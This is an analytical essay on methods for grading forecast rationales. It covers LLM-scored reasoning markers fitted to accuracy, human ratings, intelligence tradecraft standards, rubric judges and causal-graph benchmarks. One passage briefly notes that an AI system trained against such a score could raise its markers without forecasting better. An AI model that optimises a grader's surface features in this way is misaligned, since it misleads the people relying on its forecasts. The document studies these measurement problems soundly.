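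The last step turns the separate scores into a single composite. The researchers first dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. Two of these were breaking a problem into sub-problems and assessing how reliable a source is, so the results can't show whether those habits help. The composite is a constant plus a weighted sum of the remaining fifty scores. Ordinary regression would choose the weights b that bring this sum as close as possible to accuracy, but with fifty overlapping patterns, some of the weights would fit accidents of the data. LASSO, a variant of regression, instead minimizes

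squared prediction error + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₅₀|).

The second term is a penalty on weights. A pattern gets a nonzero weight only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty, so a larger λ leaves fewer patterns. The researchers chose λ by testing values on rationales they had set aside, and 19 of the fifty patterns kept a nonzero weight in the model for single forecasts. They also divided the questions into five groups and computed the composites in each group with weights fitted on the other four, so a question's outcome never influenced the composites of its own rationales.

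The table illustrates this with hand-assigned scores on five patterns for the Korean rationale, which defended a forecast of 2% by citing the shortage of time and Kim's silence on nuclear weapons. GPT-4o might have scored it differently. The last column gives each pattern's weight in the published model for single forecasts, per standard deviation of the pattern's score.

| Pattern | Predicted effect | Score | Reason for the score | Weight |
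|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Better | 2 | The approaching deadline is the first reason given | +0.001 |
| **Statistical Reasoning** | Better | 0 | No past cases or data | +0.001 |
| **Inside View** | Worse | 2 | Considers only the current standoff | 0 |
| **Forecast and Rationale Align** | Better | 2 | The text and the number both point to No | +0.023 |
| **Extreme Confidence** | Worse | 1 | The wording is mild, but 2% is nearly certain | −0.019 |

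A reader using the CHAMPS KNOW checklist would first object to the missing comparison class, but that omission barely lowers the composite score. The score depends much more on whether the forecaster's number fits the rationale and on how confident the forecaster seems, and a careful scorer could defend a 0, 1 or 2 for Extreme Confidence here.

The weights are also poor advice for forecasters. The second-largest positive weight, +0.011, is for Inevitable or Impossible, the pattern of saying that the outcome is bound to happen or can't happen. That pattern is defined almost the same way as Extreme Confidence, which has the largest negative weight. When two patterns overlap this much, each weight measures what its pattern adds once the other is in the model, so neither weight is very informative alone.

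Forecast and Rationale Align has the largest weight, although nearly every rationale shows it. It can only help identify the exceptions, such as a forecaster who explains why an event won't happen and then enters 90%. Some of these forecasters probably misread the question or mistyped the number. Those errors are worth catching, but finding them is closer to proofreading than to judging an argument.

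### What the composite predicts

In the ACE data, the composite correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at r = .19, compared with .06 for a composite built the same way from older text measures, including the comparison-class program. For the season averages of 1,770 forecaster-seasons, the correlations were .51 and .39. The researchers had preregistered both comparisons. At the forecaster level, 36 individual patterns had a clearly significant correlation with accuracy, 34 of them in the direction the researchers had predicted. One of the two exceptions was complaining that a situation is too complex to forecast, which went with slightly better accuracy.

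The comparison with older methods isn't quite even. GPT-4o receives the question and the probability as well as the rationale, while the older tools process only the rationale's words and so can't detect when the probability contradicts it. Some of GPT-4o's advantage may therefore come from the probability, and it would be useful to know how well a model could do with only the question and the probability.

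Luck dominates the score of any single forecast, so even a perfect judge's grades for reasoning would correlate only weakly with accuracy. A correlation of .19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, is therefore less weak than it sounds. Suppose that every event in a set has a true chance of 70%, and that the crowd's forecast is also 70%. Half the individual forecasts are 70%, and the other half are 80%. A perfect grader gives every 70% forecast a 1 and every 80% forecast a 0.

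The 70% forecasts always tie with the crowd. The 80% forecasts, like forecaster B's in the previous section, lose by 0.01 on average, with a variance of 0.0084. The correlation between the perfect grade and measured accuracy is half the average gap, divided by the standard deviation of all the results:

0.005 / √(0.005² + 0.0084/2) ≈ .08.

If the overconfident forecasts said 90%, the correlation would be about .15. If each forecaster instead answered fifty independent questions of the original kind, and the grader compared averages, the variance from luck would be fifty times smaller. The correlation for the same perfect grader would then be about .48.

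So a small correlation for single forecasts is no reason to dismiss the markers, and averaging alone could produce a rise like the one from .19 to .51. But .19 may not be close to the best possible, because real forecasters make mistakes much larger than ten percentage points, and large mistakes are easier to detect.

The forecaster-level figure probably also reflects things other than reasoning. One of the largest positive weights is for agreeing with a teammate, which only people in teams can do. ACE forecasters in teams were more accurate than those working alone, and teams of superforecasters were the most accurate, so this marker partly identifies who was in a good team. The season measure covers the whole life of a question, so it favors people who keep updating their forecasts. Diligent people may well both update more often and write better first rationales.

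### Weak forecasts are easier to spot than excellent ones

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. Average accuracy relative to the crowd rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third lowest. It rose by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and by 0.02 within the top three. Forecasters showed a similar pattern, though their accuracy kept rising noticeably in the upper groups.

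This seems plausible given what the composite measures. Readers have good reason to doubt a forecast if its rationale contradicts the number given or considers evidence for only one side. Without such faults, a rationale's quality depends on whether its facts are right and whether the forecaster found the ones that matter. GPT-4o had no sources for checking either. In the first section's terms, the markers can be used to detect some unsound reasoning, but they are much less useful for judging whether reasoning is well evidenced.

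The researchers then compared the composite with other information an organizer might have about a forecaster. They fitted the weights on one ACE season and applied them to the next, for 990 forecasters who met minimum activity requirements in both. The table shows the average correlation with accuracy over three pairs of seasons. For update size, smaller updates score higher because people who change their forecasts in small steps tend to be more accurate.

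| | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| **EQM composite** | .16 | .55 |
| **Accuracy in the previous season** | .13 | .70 |
| **Average size of updates** | .13 | .57 |
| **Number of forecasts per question** | .09 | .52 |
| **Composite of older text measures** | .05 | .43 |
| **Word count** | .03 | .30 |

A track record is clearly better than the text for identifying good forecasters. For judging a single forecast, the composite does slightly better than the track record, presumably because a track record doesn't show when a good forecaster has been careless. The .55 needs a small discount, because the model behind it used the number of questions a forecaster had answered as well as the markers.

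The main advantage of the markers is that they need no history. Past accuracy takes months to accumulate, and update size requires several forecasts on the same question, but the composite can be computed from a new forecaster's first rationale. The section on combining the two grades discusses how to merge this early estimate with a track record as outcomes arrive.

Karvetski and colleagues tested whether selecting forecasts could improve a crowd forecast. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question, kept the ten or twenty that ranked highest on some indicator, and compared their mean or median with that of all thirty. Choosing people by past accuracy or by their average markers gave the clearest improvements. Choosing individual forecasts by their own composite did little, particularly with the median, even though the composite was the best predictor of single forecasts.

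A few bad forecasts barely change a median. If 27 people say about 10% and three careless ones say 95%, the median is still about 10%. Removing the three improves the mean a lot but leaves the median almost unchanged. A manager with only one analyst's forecast has no such protection, so the markers should help her more than they help someone combining thirty forecasts.

### Whether the markers work on new questions

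GPT-4o's training data may have skewed the ACE results. The data run to October 2023, so they may include the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015. The model could then score a rationale higher for confirmation bias because the forecast was wrong, even if the prompt didn't give the outcome.

To deal with this, Karvetski and colleagues applied the ACE weights, without refitting them, to a later experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. ACE forecasters had given probabilities, but these forecasters gave a median and a range for a quantity, so the researchers reworded five of the sixty descriptions. The composite correlated with accuracy at .16 across 42,809 single rationales and at .46 across 2,221 forecasters, only a little below the ACE figures. Memory of the outcomes can't explain these results, because the experiment's 24 questions resolved in the summer of 2025, well after GPT-4o's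 cutoff. Team membership can't explain them either, because the forecasters wrote these rationales before they had any contact with a team.

The best evidence for the method is that it transferred to new forecasters and new questions. But the new forecasters were still humans in an organized study, answering questions with clear resolution criteria. An intelligence memo or an investment thesis might need different markers.

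### Training can raise the markers without raising accuracy

None of this shows that forecasters would become more accurate by writing rationales with better markers. A forecaster who looks up how often something has happened before may also be careful in other ways, and that carefulness could be what makes her accurate.

The ACE tournament allows a partial test because the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to probability training. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones, adjusting for the trained group's longer rationales. Training clearly increased five patterns, including Statistical Reasoning and Fact Based (most of the rationale consists of verifiable facts). The training taught these habits, so the markers do change when people write rationales differently.

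Trained and untrained forecasters were about equally accurate over three seasons, averaging −0.12 and −0.13 on the season measure. The trained group looked better in the first season, as earlier analyses of the training would suggest, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. An analysis of this size could miss a modest benefit, so it isn't good evidence that the training failed.

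Of the five patterns in the composite, only Statistical Reasoning has a nonzero weight in the forecast and forecaster models, and that weight is positive but tiny in both. Both models would therefore have predicted almost no gain in accuracy from the changes that training produced. A weight of zero doesn't make a habit worthless, because LASSO often drops a pattern when a related one already carries the same information. But an organization that taught people to cite facts and base rates would be wrong to treat the improved markers as proof of better forecasting. The same problem is more serious when a developer trains an AI system against a score of this kind.

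### How stable the scores are

Karvetski and colleagues also scored every rationale with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared the results with GPT-4o's. Agreement was moderate, with Cohen's kappa averaging .59 over the sixty patterns, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two sets of scores agreed well on whether a forecaster used polls or past data, but barely at all on some other patterns. These disagreements seem to have little effect on the composite. With Gemini's scores, it correlated with accuracy at .15 for single forecasts and .54 for forecasters, and averaging the two models' scores helped only slightly.

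Small changes to the prompt, such as shuffling the order of the patterns, made little difference, but asking about one pattern at a time changed the scores a lot. With that change, GPT-4o gave the same score as before in only 59.6% of cases in a sample of 500 rationales. When the prompt described only Forecast and Rationale Misalign, the pattern in which the number doesn't fit the text, GPT-4o found clear evidence of a mismatch in 497 of the 500. When the prompt described all sixty patterns, it had found the opposite pattern, alignment, in nearly every rationale.

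The researchers attribute this to related descriptions helping the model tell patterns apart, which seems right. If so, the meaning of a score of 2 depends on which other patterns are on the list. Anyone who shortens the list to save money, or adds patterns for a new field, should refit the weights and check them against outcomes before relying on them.

### Fluent rationales from AI systems

The markers have worked on human texts with a median length of 35 words. An AI system can easily produce several paragraphs, usually under instructions to include the same features that the markers detect. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), for example, uses a prompt that casts the model as a superforecaster, with instructions to start from comparison classes and base rates and to list the strongest arguments for a higher and for a lower estimate. The instructions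 for Metaculus's simple bots also require the time left and a scenario for each outcome.

A model that follows such a prompt will get a 2 for Statistical Reasoning and Timing on almost every question. Only 19% of human forecasters' rationales showed any statistical reasoning, so its presence gave some information about the writer. If every rationale includes statistical reasoning, its presence can't separate good forecasts from bad ones. The EQM procedure would discard such a pattern because it drops any pattern with the same score in 99% of rationales.

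The faults at the other end of the range will also be scarce, because current language models rarely write like people who guess, oversimplify or enter a number that contradicts their text. Much of the composite's signal comes from such people. A model's high composite is not a sign that it forecasts like a top human, because the weights describe how human writing relates to human accuracy.

Some markers might still be useful. A mismatch between a forecast's number and its text could be fairly common in systems that average several runs and attach a rationale from one of them. Fluent rationales could also still show confirmation bias, for example if a system searches for news that supports its first guess. There seems to be no published test of EQMs on AI rationales, so these are guesses.

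### Rubric judges

Researchers who grade AI reasoning mostly use a simpler method, in which a language model rates each reasoning trace against a rubric of a few broad qualities. For example, *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to nine fairly small models on six sets of problems in mathematics, science and common sense. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates each trace from 1 to 5 on coherence, the usefulness of each step, factual grounding, and what the rubric calls faithfulness, meaning that the trace is consistent and has no hidden shortcuts. From the text alone, a judge can assess whether a trace appears faithful, but it can't establish that the reasoning produced the answer.

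"Filtered" refers to how traces are chosen for grading. Each model attempts every problem 16 times. The researchers measure confidence in each attempt by averaging the probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model rated least likely. They then grade a sample from the most confident tenth of all traces. The idea is that a system in use will often act on the answer it is most confident in, so the reasoning behind those answers matters most.

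The reasoning grades differ a lot from accuracy. Two models that both solved 63.6% of one set of mathematics problems had reasoning scores 16.5 points apart on a 100-point scale. The most accurate model overall ranked seventh for reasoning, while a small DeepSeek model ranked second despite being second to last in accuracy. Pathak and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy hides real differences in reasoning. They may be right, but a judge biased towards a certain style would also produce reversals, and they acknowledge that judges may favour reasoning that is easier for them to read. Human annotators ranked traces in a similar order to the judge (correlation .73), which shows that the judge's preferences are similar to people's. Models with high reasoning scores on one set of problems also tended to be more accurate on the others (average rank correlation about .42).

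Separate rubric scores may also measure fewer distinct qualities than they appear to. Three of the four qualities in the Filtered Reasoning Score had correlations of at least .90 with one another, and the exception was factual grounding. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how changes to prompts affect models, found that all of its judge's separate scores correlated at .9 or more, so it kept only the overall score. Perhaps traces that are good in one way are usually good in the others, or perhaps the judge's separate scores all reflect a single overall assessment.

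The Filtered Reasoning Score gives the judge the correct answer, which makes sense for a mathematics problem but is its most awkward feature for forecasting. A forecast has no correct answer yet when the user needs the grade, and a judge given the outcome later may mark down good reasoning because the forecast was unlucky.

Two recent papers use rubric judges on forecasts of numerical series rather than yes-or-no events. *TFRBench* (2026) presents a benchmark whose judge compares a system's reasoning with a reference explanation. The judge also gives credit for different events if they explain the forecast, and penalizes contradictions between the text and the numbers. *TimeOmni-o1* (2026) presents a model that reasons about such series and forecasts them, and uses a control that avoids part of the problem of taste. GPT-5.4 rates how well each of the model's traces supports its output, and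 the researchers compare the ratings for matching pairs of trace and output with those for mismatched pairs. The matching pairs scored much higher, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding fluent text. But on questions about understanding a series, the average rating was 4.43 for wrong answers and 4.90 for right ones, so a reader would learn little from a score of 4.5 on one trace about whether to believe the answer.

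EQMs have an advantage over all of these rubrics because their weights for each pattern are fitted to outcomes. The Filtered Reasoning Score averages its four qualities without evidence that they matter equally. But the rubrics have been used on the kind of text that AI systems write. The obvious experiment is to score AI rationales on a long list of patterns, fit new weights to the outcomes, and test those weights on later questions and on systems not used in the fitting.

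*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, Prophet Arena, that already has the material for this test. It gives every model the same news and market prices for live prediction-market questions, and stores a short rationale with each probability. Because all the models work from the same information, differences in their rationales would mostly reflect how they used it. The test would still be hard, because the Brier scores of the models the paper highlights ranged only from 0.184 to 0.219, and the market itself scored 0.187. With differences that small, even a perfect grader would need a great many forecasts to show that it could tell good reasoning from bad. Another limitation is that three quarters of the questions were about sport.

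## Rating rationales by human readers

Most people judge a forecast's explanation by reading it. A reader who knows the subject can notice a false claim or a missing consideration that no list of patterns covers. Forecasting tournaments have produced enough ratings and outcomes to test whether such readers can also tell which forecasts will be accurate.

### How a rating scheme works

In the last season of the ACE tournament, the Good Judgment Project showed rationales from its main platform as "tips" to forecasters on a parallel platform, who rated them. The raters had already forecast on the same questions, so they knew the background, and they could revise their forecasts after rating a tip. They rated the tips before the questions resolved, so they couldn't judge the reasoning by the outcome. Karvetski and colleagues later used the ratings as a benchmark for their markers.

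The raters saw the rationale but not the probability. This presumably stopped them from rewarding forecasters for agreeing with them, but it also kept them from noticing when a probability was too extreme for the reasons given. For example, the two sentences about the Korean talks could accompany a forecast of 2% or 20%.

Each rater gave each rationale one overall grade, from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful), according to how well it used the CHAMPS KNOW checklist. A single grade is quick to give, but raters must each decide how much each of the ten items should count.

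Some raters are also harsher than others. Suppose Ann's grades average 2.5 and Ben's average 3.5, and each gives a 3 to a different rationale. Ann's 3 is half a point above her average, while Ben's is half a point below his. Subtracting each rater's average would correct for this, unless Ann happened to get the weaker rationales. A better method is to compare raters on rationales they have both read, or to fit a model in which each grade is the sum of the rationale's quality, the rater's leniency and random error.

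Both versions need enough overlap between raters, which is hard to arrange when thousands of rationales go to whoever is available. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark point out in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that existing guidelines for measuring agreement don't discuss such designs. Karvetski and colleagues use plain averages, which matters less when a rationale has many raters, because harsh and lenient ratings tend to cancel out.

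### What the ratings predicted

The researchers kept only rationales that addressed yes-or-no questions, had at least ten words, and had received at least three ratings. This left 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, or about eleven each. A rationale's average rating correlated with the accuracy of its forecast at only r = .07. On the same rationales, the EQM composite, with weights fitted on the three earlier seasons, correlated with accuracy at r = .23.

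As with the older text measures, the comparison favours the markers somewhat, because GPT-4o saw the probability and the raters didn't.

The ratings did help identify some bad forecasts. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by rating, average accuracy relative to the crowd rose from −0.10 in the lowest group to −0.05 in the third lowest. They found no significant difference within the middle three groups or within the top three, so a rating of 5 was no better a sign of accuracy than a 4.

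Ratings were much better at identifying good forecasters. Among 141 people with at least ten rated rationales, the average rating correlated with accuracy at .40, against .50 for the composite. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = .097), but the sample is small. Lowering the minimum to five rationales increased the sample to 242 people and gave correlations of .36 and .48 (p = .028), so the composite probably has an advantage here too.

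Raters often disagreed with one another. Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability* gives the formula for Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement on which GPT-4o and Gemini scored .59:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (100% − chance agreement).

Among 850 pairs of raters who had graded at least 100 of the same rationales, kappa averaged .24, or about a quarter of the agreement possible beyond chance. For example, if two raters would give the same grade to 25% of rationales by chance, a kappa of .24 means they gave the same grade to about 43%.

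This standard is strict because it treats grades of 3 and 4 as just as much of a disagreement as grades of 1 and 5. A harsh rater will also disagree with a lenient one even if they rank every rationale in the same order. The correlation between two raters' grades, which is not affected by harshness, was a little higher at .33.

It would be easy to conclude that the ratings predicted so little because they were noisy, but averaging removes most of the noise. If any two raters correlate at r, the averages of two separate panels of k raters should correlate at

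k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 11 × .33 / (1 + 10 × .33) ≈ .84.

A second panel of eleven would have ranked the rationales in much the same order, but the ratings had little to do with whether the forecasts were accurate. Removing the remaining noise in the ratings would raise their correlation with accuracy only from .07 to about .08.

### What raters reward

Much of the raters' agreement was about length. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated at .62 with its average rating, but at −.03 with the accuracy of the forecast. (Taking the square root means that going from 25 words to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 225.)

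Raters also liked facts, and their ratings correlated at .64 with the Fact Based marker. Longer texts tend to contain more facts, so Karvetski and colleagues put length and fifty markers into one regression to separate their contributions. Length still had the largest weight in predicting the ratings. In a second regression, which predicted accuracy from the same features, Extreme Confidence had the largest weight, and it was negative. Forecasters who wrote that something "will" happen tended to be less accurate, but this marker had almost no weight in the regression for ratings.

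The raters correctly gave lower grades to vague generalities, gut feeling and oversimplification, as forecasts with those faults were less accurate. Their mistake was mostly in how much weight they gave to different features.

Could a grader simply correct the ratings for length? From the three correlations, one can work out how ratings would relate to accuracy among rationales of equal length:

(.07 + .62 × .03) / √(1 − .62²) ≈ .11.

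That is an improvement, but it is still only half of the composite's .23. Length was therefore only part of the problem.

Raters were told to judge how well a rationale used a ten-item checklist, and a two-sentence rationale can't cover ten items. Those who favoured long texts may therefore have been following their instructions. They don't seem to have followed them closely, though. Comparison classes come first on the checklist, but Statistical Reasoning, the marker for past cases and data, has no weight in the researchers' LASSO model of the ratings. The Fact Based marker may have absorbed some of its effect.

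The earlier comparison of indicators showed that a rationale's length is a better sign of a good forecaster than of a good forecast. People who write a lot are somewhat more likely to be diligent, but their longest rationales don't necessarily accompany their best forecasts. This may be one reason why the ratings were so much better at identifying good forecasters than good forecasts.

### How detail can mislead

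Some kinds of detail ought to make a reader less confident in a forecast. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested how people respond to such detail with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations.

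An invasion and a suspension together can't be more probable than a suspension alone, because every case of both is also a case of suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. Students made the same error, giving 3.1% to a California earthquake that causes a deadly flood and 2.2% to a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

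Suppose the chance of an invasion was 2%, the chance of a suspension after an invasion was 20%, and the chance of a suspension without one was 0.1%. Then

invasion and suspension: 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%

suspension for any reason: 0.4% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.5%.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to think about the probability of the effect given its cause, here 20%, and that this raises their estimate for the whole story.

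Since nobody saw both versions, the experiment can't show which group was further from a sensible estimate. People who read only about a suspension may have failed to think of Poland and given too low a number. In that case, the detail about Poland helped the other group by reminding them of a way a suspension could happen. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination, but they object to using a scenario's plausibility as a measure of its probability.

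They asked for probabilities, not grades, but the finding suggests how a detailed rationale could mislead a rater. Details can be evidence or assumptions. In the Korean case, "Beijing has sent out invitations for 28 December" would have been evidence and, if true, should have raised anyone's estimate of the probability that the talks would resume. "Beijing will press Kim, Kim will offer a freeze, and Washington will accept it" is a chain of assumptions. If each step has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole chain has a probability of 0.7³, or about 34%. A fourth such step would make the story more complete but lower its probability to about 24%. A rubric that gives credit for detail should at least specify which kind raters should look for.

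### A setting where readers did better

The Forecasting Research Institute's later experiment, Team Dynamics, did not reproduce the poor result for single forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues used this same experiment to test the markers on new questions. Participants rated one another's rationales from 1 to 5 by how helpful each was for updating their own forecasts. The table shows the correlations with accuracy in both settings.

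| | Human ratings | EQM composite |
|---|---|---|
| **ACE, single forecasts** | .07 | .23 |
| **ACE, forecasters** | .40 | .50 |
| **Team Dynamics, single forecasts** | .19 | .16 |
| **Team Dynamics, forecasters** | .33 | .46 |

With 42,809 rationales, even the small gap between .19 and .16 is statistically significant. The ratings also still distinguished better forecasts from worse ones in the middle and top thirds of the range, where the composite was of little help. For forecasters, the markers again did clearly better.

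The raters still rewarded length. The square root of word count correlated with helpfulness at .53, more strongly than any single marker. A model fitted to the ACE ratings also predicted the new ratings fairly well (r = .54), so readers in the two settings had broadly similar tastes.

Karvetski and colleagues list several differences between the settings but don't test which one mattered. The instructions seem the most likely explanation. A rater asked whether a text would help them update is much closer to judging whether it is informative about the outcome than a rater asked whether it applies a checklist.

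The type of question may also have helped. Team Dynamics forecasters estimated quantities, and a rationale for a quantity can state its current value and how much it usually changes. Those facts are often most of what a forecaster needs, so a reader who rewards facts will tend to reward accuracy too. They also let the reader estimate the forecast fairly well, even when it isn't shown.

A third possible explanation is that the raters may have seen fewer of the short, careless rationales that are easiest to mark down. The rated ACE rationales averaged 133 words, compared with 60 for the 55,463 ACE rationales in the main analysis. This can't be the whole explanation, because the composite did well on the same texts. Accuracy was also measured differently. Team Dynamics forecasts were ranked among all the forecasts on the same question, which limits the effect of a few very large errors.

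Using both methods is worthwhile where readers do well. In Team Dynamics, the ratings and the composite correlated at only .26, so each captured information the other missed. The best weighted combination of the two would correlate with the accuracy of single forecasts at about .22. In ACE, adding the ratings to the composite would have left its correlation with accuracy practically unchanged at .23. An organiser can't know in advance which case applies, so it makes sense to test a rating question on a few hundred resolved forecasts before relying on it.

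### Prizes for the best rationale

Forecasting platforms sometimes offer prizes for the best rationales, with judges or other users choosing the winners. The ACE results are discouraging for this practice because prizes go to the top-rated rationales, and among those, higher ratings did not predict more accurate forecasts. Forecasters' average accuracy even appeared to fall as ratings rose within the top third, although the drop could be chance (p = .094). A platform that picks winners this way will probably reward long, factual texts.

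That may be what the platform wants. A well-sourced summary is useful to other forecasters even if its writer makes a poor forecast, and the prize rewards work that an outcome score doesn't measure. But the platform shouldn't present the winners as its best forecasters, and a word limit would help.

A more direct approach would be to pay writers for how much their rationales improve readers' forecasts. ACE raters forecast before they read a tip and could revise afterwards, so a platform with the same design could compare each reader's Brier scores before and after. If a reader moves from 30% to 15% after reading a rationale and the event doesn't happen, her score improves from 0.09 to 0.0225. The writer's prize could depend on the average improvement over many readers and questions, so a persuasive but misleading rationale would reduce it. The platform would have to wait for outcomes, though,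 and one lucky outcome would improve the score of every reader who had moved towards it.

### Grading intelligence reports

The US intelligence community has been grading written reasoning for almost two decades. The National Intelligence University traces the practice to the attacks of September 2001 and to the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which stated levels of confidence without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required regular evaluation of analysts' work, and in 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set out standards for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI reapproved them in 2023 and evaluates hundreds of reports against them.

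ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, the 2015 text of the directive, lists nine "tradecraft" standards. Among other things, analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgments. They must also express likelihood in set terms, so "likely" means 55–80%, and the 2% forecast on the Korean talks would be "almost no chance" or "remote". The Korean rationale would do badly on most of the nine, since it cites no source and considers no alternative.

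One of the standards is accuracy, but an evaluator reading a new report can't know whether its judgments will prove right. Under the directive, analysts should be clear enough about likelihood and timing for someone to check the judgments later, and shouldn't avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. Evaluators using ODNI's rating scale therefore grade accuracy by whether the judgments are unclear, conditioned or unconditioned. An analyst can get full marks for accuracy with a clear forecast that turns out to be false.

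According to *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019), two raters assess each report and agree on a grade, a third checks the result, and the raters write comments to explain their grades. The scale also includes an instruction to allow for a report's length, purpose and deadline, which the tournament rubric lacked.

In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman ask whether the directive is up to its task. This would require, among other things, that different raters give the same report similar grades, and an experiment at the University of Melbourne tested whether they do. Fifteen people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience marking essays graded 64 reports about invented intelligence problems, using a slightly adapted version of ODNI's scale. They first trained for two hours, comparing their grades on sample reports until they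 agreed on how to apply the criteria.

Even so, the reliability of a single rater was only .37, on a scale from 0 to 1. This isn't strictly comparable with the .33 for pairs of ACE raters, because differences in raters' harshness count as disagreement here, but the two figures are close even though the intelligence scale is much more detailed. Averaging ratings helped here too, raising reliability to .61 for three raters and .90 for all fifteen. Dropping the standard on visual information raised the figure for three raters to .76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would have.

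ODNI's procedure also involves three people, but they don't grade independently. Discussion can correct a misreading but can also let the more confident rater win. The experiment didn't compare discussion with averaging ratings, or test whether better-rated reports reached more accurate conclusions.

Afterwards, the raters complained that the scale rewarded the presence of features more than their quality. One said it gave too much credit for separating information under headings. Another described a report that scored highly without addressing the question. The raters also had to give a lower grade to an analyst who explained a probability badly than to one who didn't explain it at all, so analysts who know this will be tempted to leave the explanation out.

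Written standards also leave room for disputes about motive. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered 19 reports retracted or substantially revised because they failed tradecraft standards and were not independent of politics. A presidential advisory board had selected them after reviewing hundreds. In *Pulling Reports Playing Politics*, Stabile examined one of the 19, a partly redacted assessment of women's role in white supremacist violence, found the analysis strong, and linked its withdrawal to the administration's political agenda. Several independent raters who did not know who wrote a report or who wanted it withdrawn would give a more credible verdict than either side can. Without access to the report's sources, though, they could judge only how well it is argued.

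## Checking the evidence and the causal story after the event

Once a question has resolved, a grader can judge how well a rationale is argued and also check which events led to the outcome, and whether the forecaster had noticed them or read the articles that mattered. These checks are easiest with AI forecasters, because developers can record every search and source. But by then the grader also knows the outcome, which makes it hard to judge the forecast fairly.

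### How WorldReasoner works

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check. The benchmark has 345 resolved questions, 97 from Polymarket and 248 that a language model wrote from news articles. Each question has a simulated date, usually halfway between its opening and its resolution. An AI agent can search a stored collection of articles, but a filter hides those from that date onwards so that the agent can't look up the answer. The agent then submits an answer with a probability, its sources and, in some settings, a causal graph, which is a set of dated events with arrows from causes to effects.

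Two other agents build a reference graph for each question, using articles published up to the question's resolution. The first explains how the outcome came about. The second turns that explanation into dated events and gives each event two scores between 0 and 1, one for how strongly it affected the outcome and one for the agent's confidence in that rating. The key events are the five with the highest product of the two scores.

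A reference graph must have more than ten events, so the agent adds intermediate causes if there are too few. That seems a poor rule for questions that resolve No because nothing happened. For example, a graph explaining why the six-party talks on North Korea did not resume would need more than ten events, most of which would be padding.

Chi and colleagues grade the agent's evidence and reasoning with two fractions:

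source precision = cited articles that are also in the reference set / all cited articles

key-event recall = key events that are also in the agent's graph / 5

An event in the agent's graph matches a key event if their descriptions share enough words and their dates are within seven days of each other.

Suppose an agent forecasts on 1 November that a coalition government has a 20% chance of falling by the end of the year. It cites eight articles, five of which are in the reference set, so its source precision is 62.5%. Its graph includes an October quarrel over the budget, the deal that ended the quarrel, polls that give the coalition parties reason to fear an election, and a budget vote on 25 November. The government then falls. The key events are the quarrel, a leaked recording, a minister's resignation, one party's withdrawal and a lost confidence vote. Of these, the graph includes only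 the quarrel, so the agent's key-event recall is 20%.

### What the scores showed

Chi and colleagues tested six models on up to 120 questions each. For each model, they excluded questions that opened before its training cutoff, leaving 525 pairs of model and question. Accuracy in the table is the share of correct answers.

| | Accuracy | Source precision | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No search** | 58.7% | – | – |
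| **No search, graph required** | 56.6% | – | 4.9% |
| **Search** | 68.8% | 62.9% | – |
| **Search, graph required** | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| **Same, one day before resolution** | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |
| **Live web, graph required** | 88.8% | – | 10.5% |

Search improved accuracy by about ten points. Also requiring a graph lowered it by about four points, and all six models had worse Brier scores with the graph than with search alone, though the difference was tiny for GPT-5.4. Chi and colleagues suggest that finding the causes of an event and turning them into a probability are separate skills, and that agents are weaker at the second.

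A recall of 9.8% means that agents found about one key event for every two questions. Recall is low partly because the matching is strict, and it rises to 14.2% with a method that recognises paraphrases.

In the last row, agents with live web access reached 88.8% accuracy, presumably because they could look up many of the answers, yet they found hardly more of the key events. If knowing what happened barely improves recall, the score may mostly reflect whether an agent picks the same events from a long story as the agent that built the reference.

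Source precision looks more promising than key-event recall. When agents had both search and a graph, source precision averaged 62.6% for correct forecasts and 48.0% for incorrect ones, while key-event recall was 10.8% and 8.0%. But with search alone, source precision was 63.7% and 61.5%. Chi and colleagues conclude that good sources matter most when an agent also has to reason explicitly about causes. That is possible, but the models all answered questions from the same set of 120, and one of the six models cited better sources when it was wrong. The gap of almost fifteen points needs to be replicated on new questions before anyone relies on it.

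### Errors in the reference

Paid reviewers checked 492 of the events in the reference graphs. They accepted 68.3%, rejected 23.0% for factual errors, and left the other 8.7% unsettled. The most common error was a source that didn't support the event, followed by wrong dates and events the reviewers couldn't verify as described.

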